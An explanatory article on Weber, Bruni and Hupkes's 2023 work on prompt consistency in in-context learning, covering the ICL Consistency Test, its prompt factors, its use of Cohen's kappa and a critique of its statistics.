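# Weber, Bruni and Hupkes on prompt consistency and the ICL consistency test

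## What a prompt contains, and why accuracy does not show consistency

Prompt consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to the same question when someone changes parts of the prompt that should not matter. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it is given to continue. The prompt usually has an instruction, often a few worked examples, and then the question. The same question can be asked with many different prompts, and by the early 2020s researchers had noticed that the choice of prompt could change a model's answers and its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers).

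Lucas Weber, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes worked on this problem in two papers published in 2023. Weber was then a doctoral student at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Bruni, at Osnabrück University, and Hupkes, at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, were the advisers, according to Weber's profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. *Mind the instructions* studies which choices in writing a prompt make a model's answers unstable, and how those choices affect one another. Its companion paper, *The ICL Consistency Test*, turns the method into a test that anyone can run on a new model, with ready-made prompts and a score.

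### One prompt, taken apart

An appendix to *Mind the instructions* contains a complete prompt. The prompt opens with the question of whether a "Hypothesis" follows from a "Premise" (True), contradicts it (False) or is independent of it (Neither). The first premise is a short passage about Kirklees Stadium in Huddersfield, England, and the hypothesis is that the stadium is in Scotland. The three options follow, and then the word "ANSWER" and the correct option, False.

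Then the same instruction appears with a new premise: Jonathan Smith, better known as Lil Jon, is an American rapper, producer and DJ who formed a group in 1997 and released albums with it until 2004. The hypothesis is "Jonathan Smith spent much of his time in China." The options follow, and the prompt ends with "ANSWER", which the model has to complete. The answer should be Neither, because the premise gives no information about where Smith spent his time.

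| Part of the prompt | In this case | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction template | The fixed wording around each premise and hypothesis | States the task and wraps each question |
| In-context example | The stadium question with its answer, False | Shows the task already solved |
| Question | The passage on Smith and the claim about China | Gives the model something to answer |
| Permitted answers | True, Neither, False | Fixes what counts as an answer |

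The permitted answers are part of the template, so they change when the template changes. For their consistency experiments, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes took templates from PromptSource, a crowdsourced collection, and they show the Smith question in four of them. In one, the permitted answers about the China claim are "true", "false" and "inconclusive". In another they are "yes", "no" and "maybe", and in a third they are "guaranteed", "possible" and "impossible". The right answer is "inconclusive", "maybe" or "possible", depending on the template, but all three are the same answer to the same question.

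The four templates ask nearly, but not exactly, the same question. One tells the model to use "the above description and what you know about the world", while another asks for a judgement "based on that information". Someone who knows a little about American rap might reasonably call the China claim incorrect under the first wording and inconclusive under the second. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes treat their templates as equivalent in meaning. That seems fair for most questions, but it is a judgement about English, and every measurement of consistency depends on a similar judgement.

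### Three ways to fit a model to a task

Getting an answer out of a model in this way is in-context learning, or ICL: the prompt tells the model what the task is, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay as they were. With solved examples in the prompt, researchers speak of few-shot learning, and without any, of zero-shot learning. Both papers study the few-shot case. If the prompt holds $k$ examples, each a question $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, and then a new question $x$, the authors take as the model's answer

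$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

where $C$ is the set of permitted answers. In words, they take whichever permitted answer the model rates as most probable, given everything before it. "Everything" includes the order of the examples and the phrasing of the instruction, since the template wraps each $x$. Nothing in the formula makes the answer independent of such details. If a model ignores them, it does so because of what it picked up in training.

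In task tuning, the older method, developers train the model's parameters on examples of one task, often thousands, until its errors on that task stop falling. This costs more than ICL and produces a model for only one task, though in 2023 task-tuned models still scored higher than models using ICL on most common benchmarks. Instruction tuning also changes the parameters, but it uses many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model gets better at following instructions in general. Weber and colleagues compare Meta's LLaMA models, which are not instruction-tuned and which they call "vanilla", with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA.

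The Smith question is an example of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It comes from a dataset called ANLI (Adversarial NLI). ANLI's makers trained models on earlier NLI datasets and had people write questions that those models got wrong. They then improved the models and repeated the process, so each round of questions is harder than the last. The other main dataset, MNLI, is older and easier. It draws on sources as different as fiction, government documents and telephone conversations.

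### Equal scores, different answers

Benchmarks normally report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Weber and colleagues explain what accuracy leaves out with two prompts that ask the same question about a sentence's sentiment. The first is "Please state whether the following sentence is positive, negative, or neutral", followed by the sentence. The second gives the sentence first and then asks the model to "classify its sentiment" with the same three options. A model could get the same proportion right with each prompt, but on different sentences. Its accuracy would then be the same even though many of its answers had changed.

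Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with each of two wordings of a prompt. The two sets of 60 could be identical. If they were unrelated, they would share about 36 questions on average. They could also share as few as 20, since 60 + 60 exceeds 100 by 20. In that case, the model is right on 40 questions only with the first wording and on another 40 only with the second, so changing the wording changes 80 of the 100 answers while accuracy stays at 60%.

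Two prompts with the same accuracy have less room to disagree as that accuracy rises. If both have accuracy $a$, the share of questions right under both is at least $2a - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative). At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the prompts must share at least 80 correct answers and can disagree on at most 20 questions. Middling accuracy hardly limits inconsistency, and the models of 2023 had middling accuracy or worse on ANLI.

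Weber, Bruni and Hupkes give two reasons to measure consistency as well as accuracy. The first is that accuracy alone can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In the case above, the model gets each of the 100 sentences right under at least one wording, so the thing to fix is its dependence on wording. Someone who sees only the two 60% scores will probably conclude that the model needs to learn more about sentiment. The second reason is that a new method that raises accuracy with one prompt may do nothing with the next, and testing it across many prompts is the only way to find out.

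Consistency cannot replace accuracy. A model that answers "Neither" to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, give the example of a model that answers "Marrakesh" to a question in English and "Marrakesch" to its German translation. The answers agree, but both are wrong, since the correct answer is Rabat. The two measures should therefore be used together. Weber and colleagues measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement and corrects for chance.

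Ohmer's work with Bruni and Hupkes treats consistency more philosophically, as a sign of understanding, because anyone who understands a question should answer it the same way in any form. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) had ChatGPT itself translate NLI questions and their instructions, so that the test did not depend on anyone else's interpretation, and compared its answers to the original and translated versions. Consistency was 0.74 from English to German and 0.67 from English to Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 2024 paper extends the method to the model's own paraphrases.

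### What researchers knew by 2023

Earlier work had already found ICL unstable. According to Weber and colleagues' summary, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that the order of the in-context examples strongly affects performance, and Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that models tend to give answers that are frequent among the examples or that came up recently.

Min and colleagues (2022) found that giving models examples with wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. The kind of text in the examples and the range of possible answers mattered more. On this account, the examples show a model what sort of thing to produce but teach it rather little about how to get from question to answer. Yoo and colleagues (2022) qualified this finding, reporting that correct answers do matter, but that how much depends on factors such as the size of the model and how wordy the instruction is.

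Researchers had also questioned whether models understand instructions. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, which neither of the 2023 papers cites, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 NLI templates. Some gave sensible instructions. Others were irrelevant, such as one with a remark about overboiled bonito flakes between the premise and hypothesis, or misleading, such as one that asked whether the premise was sports news. In every model tested, the irrelevant templates worked as well as the sensible ones, however many examples the model had to learn from.

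Misleading templates gave mixed results. T0, an instruction-tuned model, learned just as fast when the template asked a related but wrong question, whether one sentence paraphrased the other. It did significantly worse over much of the range when the template asked about something unrelated to NLI. GPT-3 was the largest model in the study and the only one that Webson and Pavlick tested by in-context learning. With 16 examples, it showed no practical difference between sensible, irrelevant and misleading templates, and did badly only when there was no template text. Most of the other models learned from the examples by updating their parameters, so their results apply less directly to ICL. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered much more than the meaning of the template.

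In the findings on order and frequency, the models changed their answers when irrelevant details changed. Yet they often kept the same answers when the instruction asked for something else entirely. A consistency test detects only the first of these faults. A model that ignored instructions would do very well on the part of the test that varies them.

Weber and colleagues found no account of how these effects combine. Yoo's result already suggests that the effects cannot be studied separately, because correct examples may matter under a wordy instruction but not under a terse one. The same could be true of almost any advice about prompts. A trick that works with one template and two examples may do nothing, or do harm, with another template and five examples. Weber and colleagues therefore varied a set of factors, including the template and the number of examples, in every possible combination.

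### GenBench and the place of the test in it

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes wrote the second paper for GenBench, a project that aims to make tests of generalisation routine in language model research. Generalisation here means applying what a model has learned to cases unlike those it learned from. The project is based on a survey by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (natural language processing), which sorts more than 400 papers by five properties. The properties are the motive for a study, the type of generalisation it tests, how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and which stages of a model's development it falls between. Researchers can mark these properties on an "evaluation card" and print it in their papers, as Weber and colleagues do in both of theirs.

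GenBench held its first workshop in Singapore in December 2023. The workshop included a "collaborative benchmarking task", an open invitation to help build a shared benchmark. GenBench's *Call for Papers* asked each contributor for a dataset or task and a paper explaining the reasons for it and testing it on some models. It especially encouraged work on large language models, "where we have no control over the training data". The ICL Consistency Test was one of the contributions, and the programme in the proceedings, GenBench (2023), lists it as a poster. Hupkes and Bruni were among the organisers.

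On the evaluation card, Weber and colleagues classify the test under robustness and generalisation across tasks. Robustness, in the survey's sense, means solving a task as people understand it rather than relying on accidental patterns in the data. In a well-known example from NLI, a negation in the hypothesis is a good clue in some datasets that the answer is "contradiction", and a model can exploit that without reading the premise. In the consistency test, the accidental patterns are in the prompt, for instance in the phrasing of the instruction.

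The survey calls a difference between training and test data a shift. Here the shift is between the pretraining data and the test data, because ICL has no training stage in between. It is also an "assumed" shift, which in the survey means that nobody has verified it. The authors could not inspect most large models' training data, so they assume it contained very little text that looked like their prompts and asked for a classification.

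That was plausible for LLaMA in 2023. It is less safe for later models, because MNLI has been public since 2018 and the PromptSource templates since 2022, and a newer model may have trained on both. If the assumption fails, a high score is weaker evidence of generalisation, since the model may have seen the questions and their answers before. A low score still means that the model gave different answers to what the authors regard as one question.

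## Choosing which parts of the prompt to vary

A consistency test can vary many parts of a prompt, but each added two-way choice doubles the number of prompts to run. Weber and colleagues began with misleading patterns in the tuning data, the best-known cause of unreliable answers in task-tuned models.

### Experiment I: do the examples mislead the model?

The negation clue in NLI data is one of these patterns, called "spurious correlations". Task-tuned models often learn such patterns and then fail on data without them. In-context examples usually come from the same datasets, so they might mislead a model in the same way.

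For each of three tasks, Weber and colleagues paired an ordinary "base" dataset, known to contain spurious correlations, with adversarial datasets on which relying on those correlations should fail. The first task was NLI, with MNLI as the base and ANLI and HANS as the adversarial sets. HANS has sentence pairs that share most of their words even though the second sentence does not follow from the first, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora (the QQP dataset) mean the same thing, and the third was to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage.

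The task-tuned models were two sizes of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters. The ICL models were LLaMA and Alpaca, each in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Weber and colleagues drew new in-context examples for every question, balanced the answers across those examples, and used several templates from the FLAN collection so that the results would not depend on a single prompt.

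In the first comparison, every model learned from base data and then answered both base and adversarial questions. The authors adjusted the scores for guessing and fitted a line through the origin for each task and type of model:

$$\text{score}_{\text{adversarial}} = \beta_1 \times \text{score}_{\text{base}}$$

A slope $\beta_1$ of 1 means the models do as well on adversarial questions as on ordinary ones. With a slope of 0.5, they lose half of their above-chance score. On all three tasks, the slopes of the ICL models were significantly closer to 1 than those of the task-tuned models, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA. The ICL models' scores were lower overall, which the slope does not show.

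The ICL slopes were still below 1, which could mean that the models relied a little on shortcuts or only that the adversarial questions were harder. One adversarial question-answering set, for instance, accepts a single answer where the ordinary set accepts three. The second comparison therefore used only adversarial questions and varied only the data the models learned from. Almost all the ICL slopes moved closer to 1 but did not quite reach it. The task-tuned models did far worse after learning from base data alone than after learning from a mixture with 20% adversarial data.

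Weber and colleagues admit that this comparison is "not 'fair'". The models differ greatly in size, and task tuning used thousands of examples, while the prompts contained only five. ANLI's creators had also used some of the task-tuned models to find its hard questions. Weber and colleagues wanted to show effects that matter in practice, and they refer readers elsewhere for a fair comparison.

The difference in the number of examples seems the most serious of these problems. Five randomly chosen examples can hardly show a statistical pattern, since perhaps one of them will contain a negation. So the experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a handful of ordinary examples does not pass on a dataset's biases. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang and colleagues planted shortcut patterns in several examples of the same prompt and reached the conclusion stated in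 the title.

A model can also learn shortcuts during pretraining. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that language models tend to link features of a text to particular answers. In one case, a model wrongly accepts a hypothesis because the same words appear in the premise. The second comparison in Experiment I could not detect such a shortcut, because the model would have it whichever examples it was given.

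An appendix to *Mind the instructions* adds an analysis of variance, which tests whether a factor accounts for more of the differences in accuracy than chance would. The statistic F is around 1 for a factor with no effect, and p is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | F | p as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of example data (base or adversarial) | 0.12 | 0.72 |
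| Model size | 31.26 | 5.71 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Instruction tuning | 12.74 | 0.0004 |
| Type of instruction | 1.34 | 0.024 |

The last p-value in the table, 0.024, cannot be right, because an F of 1.34 with 1 and 357 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.25. A p of 0.024 would need an F of about 5.1. The other three rows are correct, so the error is most likely a misplaced decimal point. Weber and colleagues write that example data was the only factor without a significant effect, but the type of instruction had no significant effect either if the p-value is corrected.

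Example data still has the smallest F of the four factors, so the correction does not make spurious correlations look more important. But the analysis is weak evidence that they have no effect. The four factors together account for less than a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and so much unexplained variation could easily hide a small effect. The table has no term for the dataset, though accuracy presumably differs a lot between datasets such as MNLI and ANLI.

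### The ten factors of Experiment II

After mostly dealing with spurious correlations, Weber and colleagues studied the prompt as a whole. Experiment II uses the same LLaMA and Alpaca models, questions from ANLI and templates from PromptSource. They divide the ten factors they vary into variance factors, which should change a model's answers, preferably for the better, and invariance factors, which should leave the answers unchanged.

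| Factor | What it switches | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7, 13, 30 or 65 billion parameters | Variance |
| Instruction tuning | Alpaca or vanilla LLaMA | Variance |
| Calibration | Corrected or raw answer probabilities | Variance |
| n-shots | Five in-context examples or two | Variance |
| Instruction quality | High-performing or low-performing templates | Variance |
| Balanced labels | Examples with their answers spread over the options, or examples drawn at random | Variance in the main text, invariance in the appendix |
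| Cross-templates | Examples in randomly chosen templates, or in the same template as the question | Invariance |
| Cross-task | Examples from QQP or from ANLI | Invariance |
| Instructions | One or the other of two templates that perform about equally well | Invariance |
| One label | Examples that all have the same answer, or a mixture | Invariance |

Calibration corrects for a model's bias towards particular answers. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the experimenter first runs the prompt with something meaningless, such as "N/A", in place of the question. If the model still favours "true", the experimenter lowers the probability of "true" on the real questions. Weber and colleagues included calibration because their smaller models tended to give the same answer to everything.

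The paper classifies balanced labels inconsistently. This may be a mistake, since the appendix also heads both of its lists "Invariance factors", but balanced labels could reasonably go in either class. Balancing helps a model that would otherwise copy the most common answer among the examples, but it should make no difference to a robust model, which would not do that.

Instruction quality is ambiguous in the same way. *Mind the instructions* treats it as a variance factor, which ought to change the answers. In *The ICL Consistency Test*, Weber and colleagues use the same two groups of templates but say that a robust model should answer consistently with either. The test keeps the last seven factors in the table, all of them choices in the prompt, and drops the division into classes. As a result, a model that learns from three extra examples and corrects its answers gets a lower consistency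 score.

### How fifteen templates became four

PromptSource has 15 templates for ANLI. Weber and colleagues ran every model with each template, keeping the rest of the setup fixed, and measured the model's accuracy and how well its answers agreed with those it gave with the other 14. The pattern of agreement was much the same in all the models, and the templates that led to higher accuracy generally also led to answers that agreed better with the rest.

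The two best templates were "Claim True False Inconclusive" and "Does It Follow That", and the two worst were "MNLI Crowdsource" and "Guaranteed Possible Impossible". All four appear in the prompts about Jonathan Smith and China. The instruction quality factor compares the two best templates with the two worst, and the instructions factor compares the two best with each other.

Picking the extremes almost guarantees a large effect for instruction quality, because the authors chose the templates for their performance with the same models on the same dataset. In Experiment I, where they did not select templates by score, the type of instruction had no detectable effect. A newer model might also rank the 15 templates differently, in which case the "high-performing" pair might not perform well with that model. The test uses the ANLI ranking for MNLI too.

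The instructions factor is also harder than it looks. The screening found two groups of accurate templates that led to very different answers. The factor compares "Claim True False Inconclusive", which is in one group with "Must Be True" and "Based on the Previous Passage", with "Does It Follow That", which is outside that group. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes therefore already had reason to expect the two templates to disagree. Two accurate templates picked at random might agree much better.

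### From 96 setups to 57,600 prompts

*Mind the instructions* reports 1,536 setups, 16 times as many as the test's 96. The difference comes from three factors that the test leaves out: model size (four sizes), instruction tuning (with or without) and calibration (with or without).

The 96 takes more explaining. Seven two-way factors should give $2^7 = 128$ combinations, and neither paper accounts for the missing 32. The probable reason is that the answers in a set of examples cannot be both balanced and all the same. That leaves three possibilities for the answers (balanced, random or all the same) where two independent factors would give four. The number of setups is then

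$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{n-shots}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{answers}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{cross-templates}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{cross-task}} \times \underbrace{4}_{\text{templates}} = 96$$

This is an inference from the factors' definitions, but it fits how the test labels its setups. Each setup has an ID with one digit per factor, which is 1 if the factor is present, 0 if it is absent and 2 if it is irrelevant to that setup. For instance, balancing would be irrelevant where all the examples have the same answer.

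With only two examples in the prompt, the three possibilities also overlap. If ANLI's three answers were equally common, two random examples would have the same answer a third of the time and would otherwise already be as balanced as two examples can be. Switching from random to balanced labels would then change the mix of answers in only one prompt in three, a much milder change than it sounds.

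Each setup uses the same 600 questions from each dataset, which makes 57,600 prompts for ANLI and the same number for MNLI. The ANLI questions are split equally among that dataset's three rounds. The sample size is a compromise, since even with 600 questions the full grid of 1,536 setups requires 921,600 answers. Weber and colleagues tested a few setups and found that the smaller sample gave much the same results as the whole dataset.

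Weber's *icl_consistency_test* makes the prompts public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The site lists the dataset's size as between 100,000 and a million entries, which is consistent with the 115,200 prompts for ANLI and MNLI together. A setup ID and a question ID together identify each prompt, and the accompanying code translates setup IDs into readable descriptions.

Users can add their own factors, including ones outside the prompt such as calibration. Weber and colleagues did this to compare LLaMA with Alpaca. They warn that adding a factor changes the overall results, so two models' overall scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same factors.

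The two papers are not independent evidence. Weber and colleagues submitted the second to GenBench as a non-archival paper, and its preprint record notes "substantial text overlap" with the first. They used the same eight models in both, and the results they report for the ICL consistency test are again on ANLI.

Other researchers have dealt with sensitivity to prompts by fixing the prompt format. *StaICC* (2025), a toolkit for testing classification by ICL, generates prompts in one format for ten datasets. It also has a separate part for diagnosing weaknesses. A fixed format makes it easier to compare results across laboratories, but a ranking of models in one format might not hold in another.

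### Do the variations keep the task the same?

As the Jonathan Smith prompts showed, the templates do not all ask quite the same question, partly because their answer words differ. One template offers "true, false, or inconclusive" and another offers "guaranteed, possible, or impossible". Suppose the premise is that a man in a chef's hat is stirring a pot, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking. Most people would call the hypothesis true, but a careful reader might hesitate to call it guaranteed, since the man could be an actor. "Impossible" is likewise stronger than "false". A model that understood both templates perfectly might therefore choose the middle answer more often under the second.

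This could be checked by looking at how the answers change. If the meaning of the words causes the changes, answers should mostly move from "true" and "false" to "possible". A model that is merely unstable would probably also switch between "true" and "impossible", or from "inconclusive" to "guaranteed". Neither paper breaks the changes down this way, and a measure of agreement alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

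The two best templates have a subtler mismatch. "Does It Follow That" offers the answers "yes, no, or maybe". The passage on Jonathan Smith doesn't imply that he spent much of his time in China, so the literal answer to whether this follows is "no". But the test uses "no" for contradictions and expects "maybe" here. The other template doesn't have this ambiguity. Some of the disagreement between the two could therefore come from a model interpreting the question too literally, which is a different fault from being affected by irrelevant wording.

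The cross-task factor changes more than the wording. It puts solved questions from QQP, about whether two questions mean the same thing, before a question about inference. According to Weber and colleagues, these examples share only their general format and the correctness of their answers with the question that follows. Yet examples are one of the main ways to tell a model what its task is. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* tested people and models on six deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they had to work out from instructions and examples. Large models trained with human feedback did about as well as the people or better. Cross-task examples could mislead a model because it has learned to work out its task from examples.

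Each question in the consistency test comes with an explicit instruction, so a good model should be able to ignore examples from another task. Weber and colleagues found that large models can do better with such examples than with none. In the main grid, though, they replace examples from the right task, so the switch also removes useful information.

Examples that all have the same answer are misleading in another way. If three answers were equally common, five random examples would all have the same answer only once in 81 draws. Someone who saw five solved questions with the answer "false" could therefore reasonably suspect that "false" was common in this set. On a hard ANLI question, it might be sensible to use that suspicion to choose between answers that seem equally likely, but not to change an answer one is sure of.

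## Measuring agreement and reading the results

Suppose a model answers the same 600 questions with two different prompts and gives the same answer to 420 of them. That is 70% agreement, but some of it would happen by luck. Two sets of answers picked at random from three equally common labels would agree on a third of the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

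Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, we multiply each label's share of the answers under one prompt by its share under the other, then add the products. If the model uses all three labels equally, $p_e = 3 \times (1/3)^2 = 0.33$, and kappa is $(0.70 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) = 0.55$.

Now suppose the model answers "true" 80% of the time and gives each of the other two labels 10% of the time with both prompts. Chance agreement rises to $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$, so the same 420 matching answers give a kappa of only $0.04/0.34 = 0.12$.

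### Does a favourite answer inflate kappa?

Weber and colleagues worried that a model could look consistent simply by always giving the same answer. To check, they calculated the entropy of each model's answers, a measure of how varied they are:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of answers with label $y$. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same label and 1.58 bits if it uses three labels equally. The 80/10/10 model above has an entropy of 0.92. An unbiased model should come close to the entropy of the correct answers. The larger and the instruction-tuned models did, while the smaller models leaned more towards a single label. The main text of the paper dismisses the worry, but an appendix concludes that the kappa values for smaller vanilla models might be too high.

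The arithmetic above suggests the opposite. A favourite label raises both raw agreement and chance agreement, so for a given level of raw agreement, kappa is lower. If the model always gives the same label with both prompts, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa, and it also occurs in AI research. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail when recommending products. The failures fell into the same category in 95.1% of cases, but one category was so common that chance alone would give 93.0% agreement, so kappa was only 0.29. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example in which two human reviewers agree on 80% of the studies they screen but have a kappa of 0.375.

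Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that $p_e$ treats every rating as if someone had made it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, gives higher values on skewed data, but it assumes a different model of chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured.

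Kappa's penalty for skewed labels seems right for prompt consistency. In medicine, the skew can come from the patients, most of whom may be healthy, and it seems harsh to lower the doctors' score for that. But in an NLI test with a fair mix of correct answers, a strong skew comes from the model. If it answers "true" to nearly everything, its matching answers are poor evidence that it is responding to the questions. A kappa of 0.12 could still come from either a heavily biased model or an unbiased one whose answers change constantly between prompts, so it helps to see the raw agreement and the share of each label as well.

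Weber and colleagues could be right about small models in one case. Suppose a model answers "true" to everything in half of the setups and "false" to everything in the other half, and switching from two examples to five never changes this. Within any one pair of setups, kappa is undefined. But if the answers from all the setups are pooled first, observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is a perfect 1. Weber and colleagues describe comparing the predictions from all setups where a factor is present with those from setups where it is absent, which sounds like pooling. Entropy calculated on pooled answers would not reveal the problem either, because half of the answers are "true" and half are "false". Calculating both measures for each pair of setups and then averaging would avoid this.

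### The two papers calculate kappa differently

*Mind the instructions* calculates kappa only on questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of the two conditions. Suppose the model gets 300 of 600 questions right with each prompt, and 225 of these are the same questions. Then it gets 375 questions right with at least one prompt. On these, the two answers can agree only if both are right, so agreement is $225/375 = 0.60$. If the three labels are used equally often, kappa is 0.40.

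The other 225 questions, which the model got wrong both times, are not counted. But every NLI question has two wrong answers, so the model could have given the same wrong answer twice or two different ones. The ICL consistency test includes these questions, and they can change the result greatly.

| The 225 questions wrong with both prompts | Agreement on all 600 | Kappa on all 600 | Kappa on the 375 |
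|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 450 (75%) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Different wrong answer every time | 225 (37.5%) | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The same answers could therefore produce a kappa of 0.40 in one paper and 0.63 in the other, so the two papers' scores cannot be compared.

Weber and colleagues chose the restricted version to make kappa depend less on accuracy, but it may make kappa depend more on it. For example, a model might be no more likely to get a question right with one prompt if it gets it right with the other, and its mistakes might fall evenly on the two wrong labels. If this model's accuracy is one third, the ordinary kappa is 0 and the restricted one is −0.20. If its accuracy is two thirds, both are 0.25, so the restricted version rises more as accuracy improves. Real models are less simple, since some questions are easier than others with any prompt, but a weak model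 probably looks less consistent in *Mind the instructions* than it would in the test.

The test filters out answers that are not among the permitted labels. This can hardly have affected the published results, because Weber, Bruni and Hupkes made their models choose among those labels and found that letting them choose any word gave the same results. The filter could matter for a model that sometimes replies with something else. If such a model answers "true" with one prompt and begins an explanation with another, most users would call that inconsistent, but the filter drops the question from the score. Anyone running the test on a new model should report how many answers the filter removed.

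### Average effects and interactions

Kappa measures how many answers change but not whether they get better. For that, the authors use a regression on accuracy:

$$\text{Acc} = \beta_1 \lambda + \beta_0$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in setups where a factor is present and 0 where it is absent. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the average accuracy without the factor, and the slope $\beta_1$, the factor's main effect, is the average gain or loss from adding it. If setups with two examples average 42% and setups with five average 44%, the main effect of n-shots is 2 percentage points. The grid contains every combination of the other factors, so in principle both groups of setups have the same mix of them.

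An average can hide a lot, though. Here is an invented case in which calibration always matters but has no main effect:

| | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With calibration | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Calibration adds 10 points with one template and subtracts 10 with the other, which makes $\beta_1$ zero. The effect of calibration depends on the template, so the two factors interact. In a three-way interaction, this dependence changes with a third factor. For instance, the pattern in the table might appear only when the examples come from another task.

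Weber and colleagues looked for interactions with an analysis of variance that includes every pair and triplet of factors. With so many tests, some would look significant by chance, so they accepted only p-values below 0.00059. This threshold is about the usual 0.05 divided by 84, the number of pairs and triplets among eight factors. The eight are presumably the original ten minus model size and instructions, each of which they analysed separately. They left out instructions because that factor overlaps with instruction quality.

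They then counted each factor's significant interactions and treated a high count as a sign of volatility. The count is a rough guide, since a tiny interaction adds as much to it as a large one. The three significant three-way interactions, all in the two smaller model sizes, had estimated effects of 3.7, −1.3 and 0.2 percentage points, and the last of these would matter to few people writing a prompt.

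### What changed the models' answers

The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the setup. For the largest, the best and worst setups were up to 40 points apart. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, because with 600 questions the standard error of a score is only about 2 points. But the grid deliberately includes bad prompts, such as a poor template after five examples from the wrong task that all have the same answer. Two sensible prompts would usually score much closer together.

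| Factor | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction quality | Largest gain, at every model size |
| Instruction tuning | Consistent gain |
| Calibration | Loss, except in the 7B models |
| n-shots | Small gain, not significant |
| Balanced labels | Small gain, not significant |
| Cross-templates | Little change or a slight gain |
| Cross-task | Loss, especially in larger models |
| One label | Loss, especially in larger models |
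| Instructions | Gain or loss, depending on the model |

Instruction quality was the strongest factor and also one of the most interactive. A good template helps a great deal on average, but it also changes the effects of the other choices. To check whether the many interactions were just a by-product of the large main effect, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes replaced instruction quality with the instructions factor, whose two templates score about equally well, and found a similar pattern. The instructions factor also had low kappa values, as expected from the screening of the templates.

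Changing the wording of the examples had almost no effect on accuracy, but similar changes to the instruction around the final question had a large one. Models still performed well when each example used a randomly chosen template, even though this varied both the phrasing and the permitted answers from one example to the next. Accuracy rose slightly in three of the four model sizes. These results fit Min and colleagues' finding that examples mostly show a model what kind of text to produce, though Experiment II does not test that explanation directly.

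Calibration had eight significant interactions, more than any other factor. On average it helped only the 7B models, as one might expect of a correction for label bias. These models reached their highest accuracy with calibration, but only with particular templates and with examples from QQP. Weber and colleagues conclude that calibration is not harmful in general and that its value depends on the rest of the setup. With a larger model, it makes sense to test calibration before relying on it.

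The number of examples and the balance of their labels had few or no interactions. The authors say that adding examples can therefore be "reliably expect[ed]" to bring "small gains". This is a bit too strong, because the average gains were not statistically significant. The evidence better supports the claim that adding a few examples or balancing their labels is unlikely to do much harm. For balancing, this is partly because it changes few of the two-example prompts.

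The kappa scores show that instruction quality affected all the models more than balanced labels did, and no model scored above 0.75 on any factor. If the models use each label equally often, a kappa of 0.75 means 83% agreement, so even in the best case about 100 of 600 answers differed. Weber and colleagues conclude that none of the models generalises robustly, which seems fair for factors such as the choice between two equivalent templates.

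### Size and instruction tuning

Instruction tuning improved consistency in both papers. Comparing Alpaca with LLaMA isolates the effect of tuning quite well, but only for one tuning recipe on one family of models.

The effect of model size is less clear. In *Mind the instructions*, consistency increases with size across the 15 templates and across the invariance factors. In the ICL consistency test, average kappa increases with size for the instruction-tuned models but not for the vanilla ones.

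The different versions of kappa could explain this. The restricted version tends to favour accurate models, and the larger models were generally more accurate. Another possible reason is that the test averages over factors, such as n-shots, that *Mind the instructions* does not count as invariance factors. The authors also suggest that the scores of small vanilla models may be too high, which would hide an improvement with size. Calculating both versions of kappa on the same stored answers would show how much of the difference comes from the formula.

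### What the average score rewards

The test's overall score is the plain average of the kappa values for all its factors, which is a problem because some of those factors ought to change a model's answers. Suppose one model gets 300 of 600 questions right with two examples and 360 right with five, changing only the 60 answers it corrects. Its agreement is 90% and its kappa for n-shots is 0.85. A second model gives the same answers with five examples as with two, so it stays at 300 and its kappa is 1. The second model has the better consistency score, although the first made better use of the extra examples.

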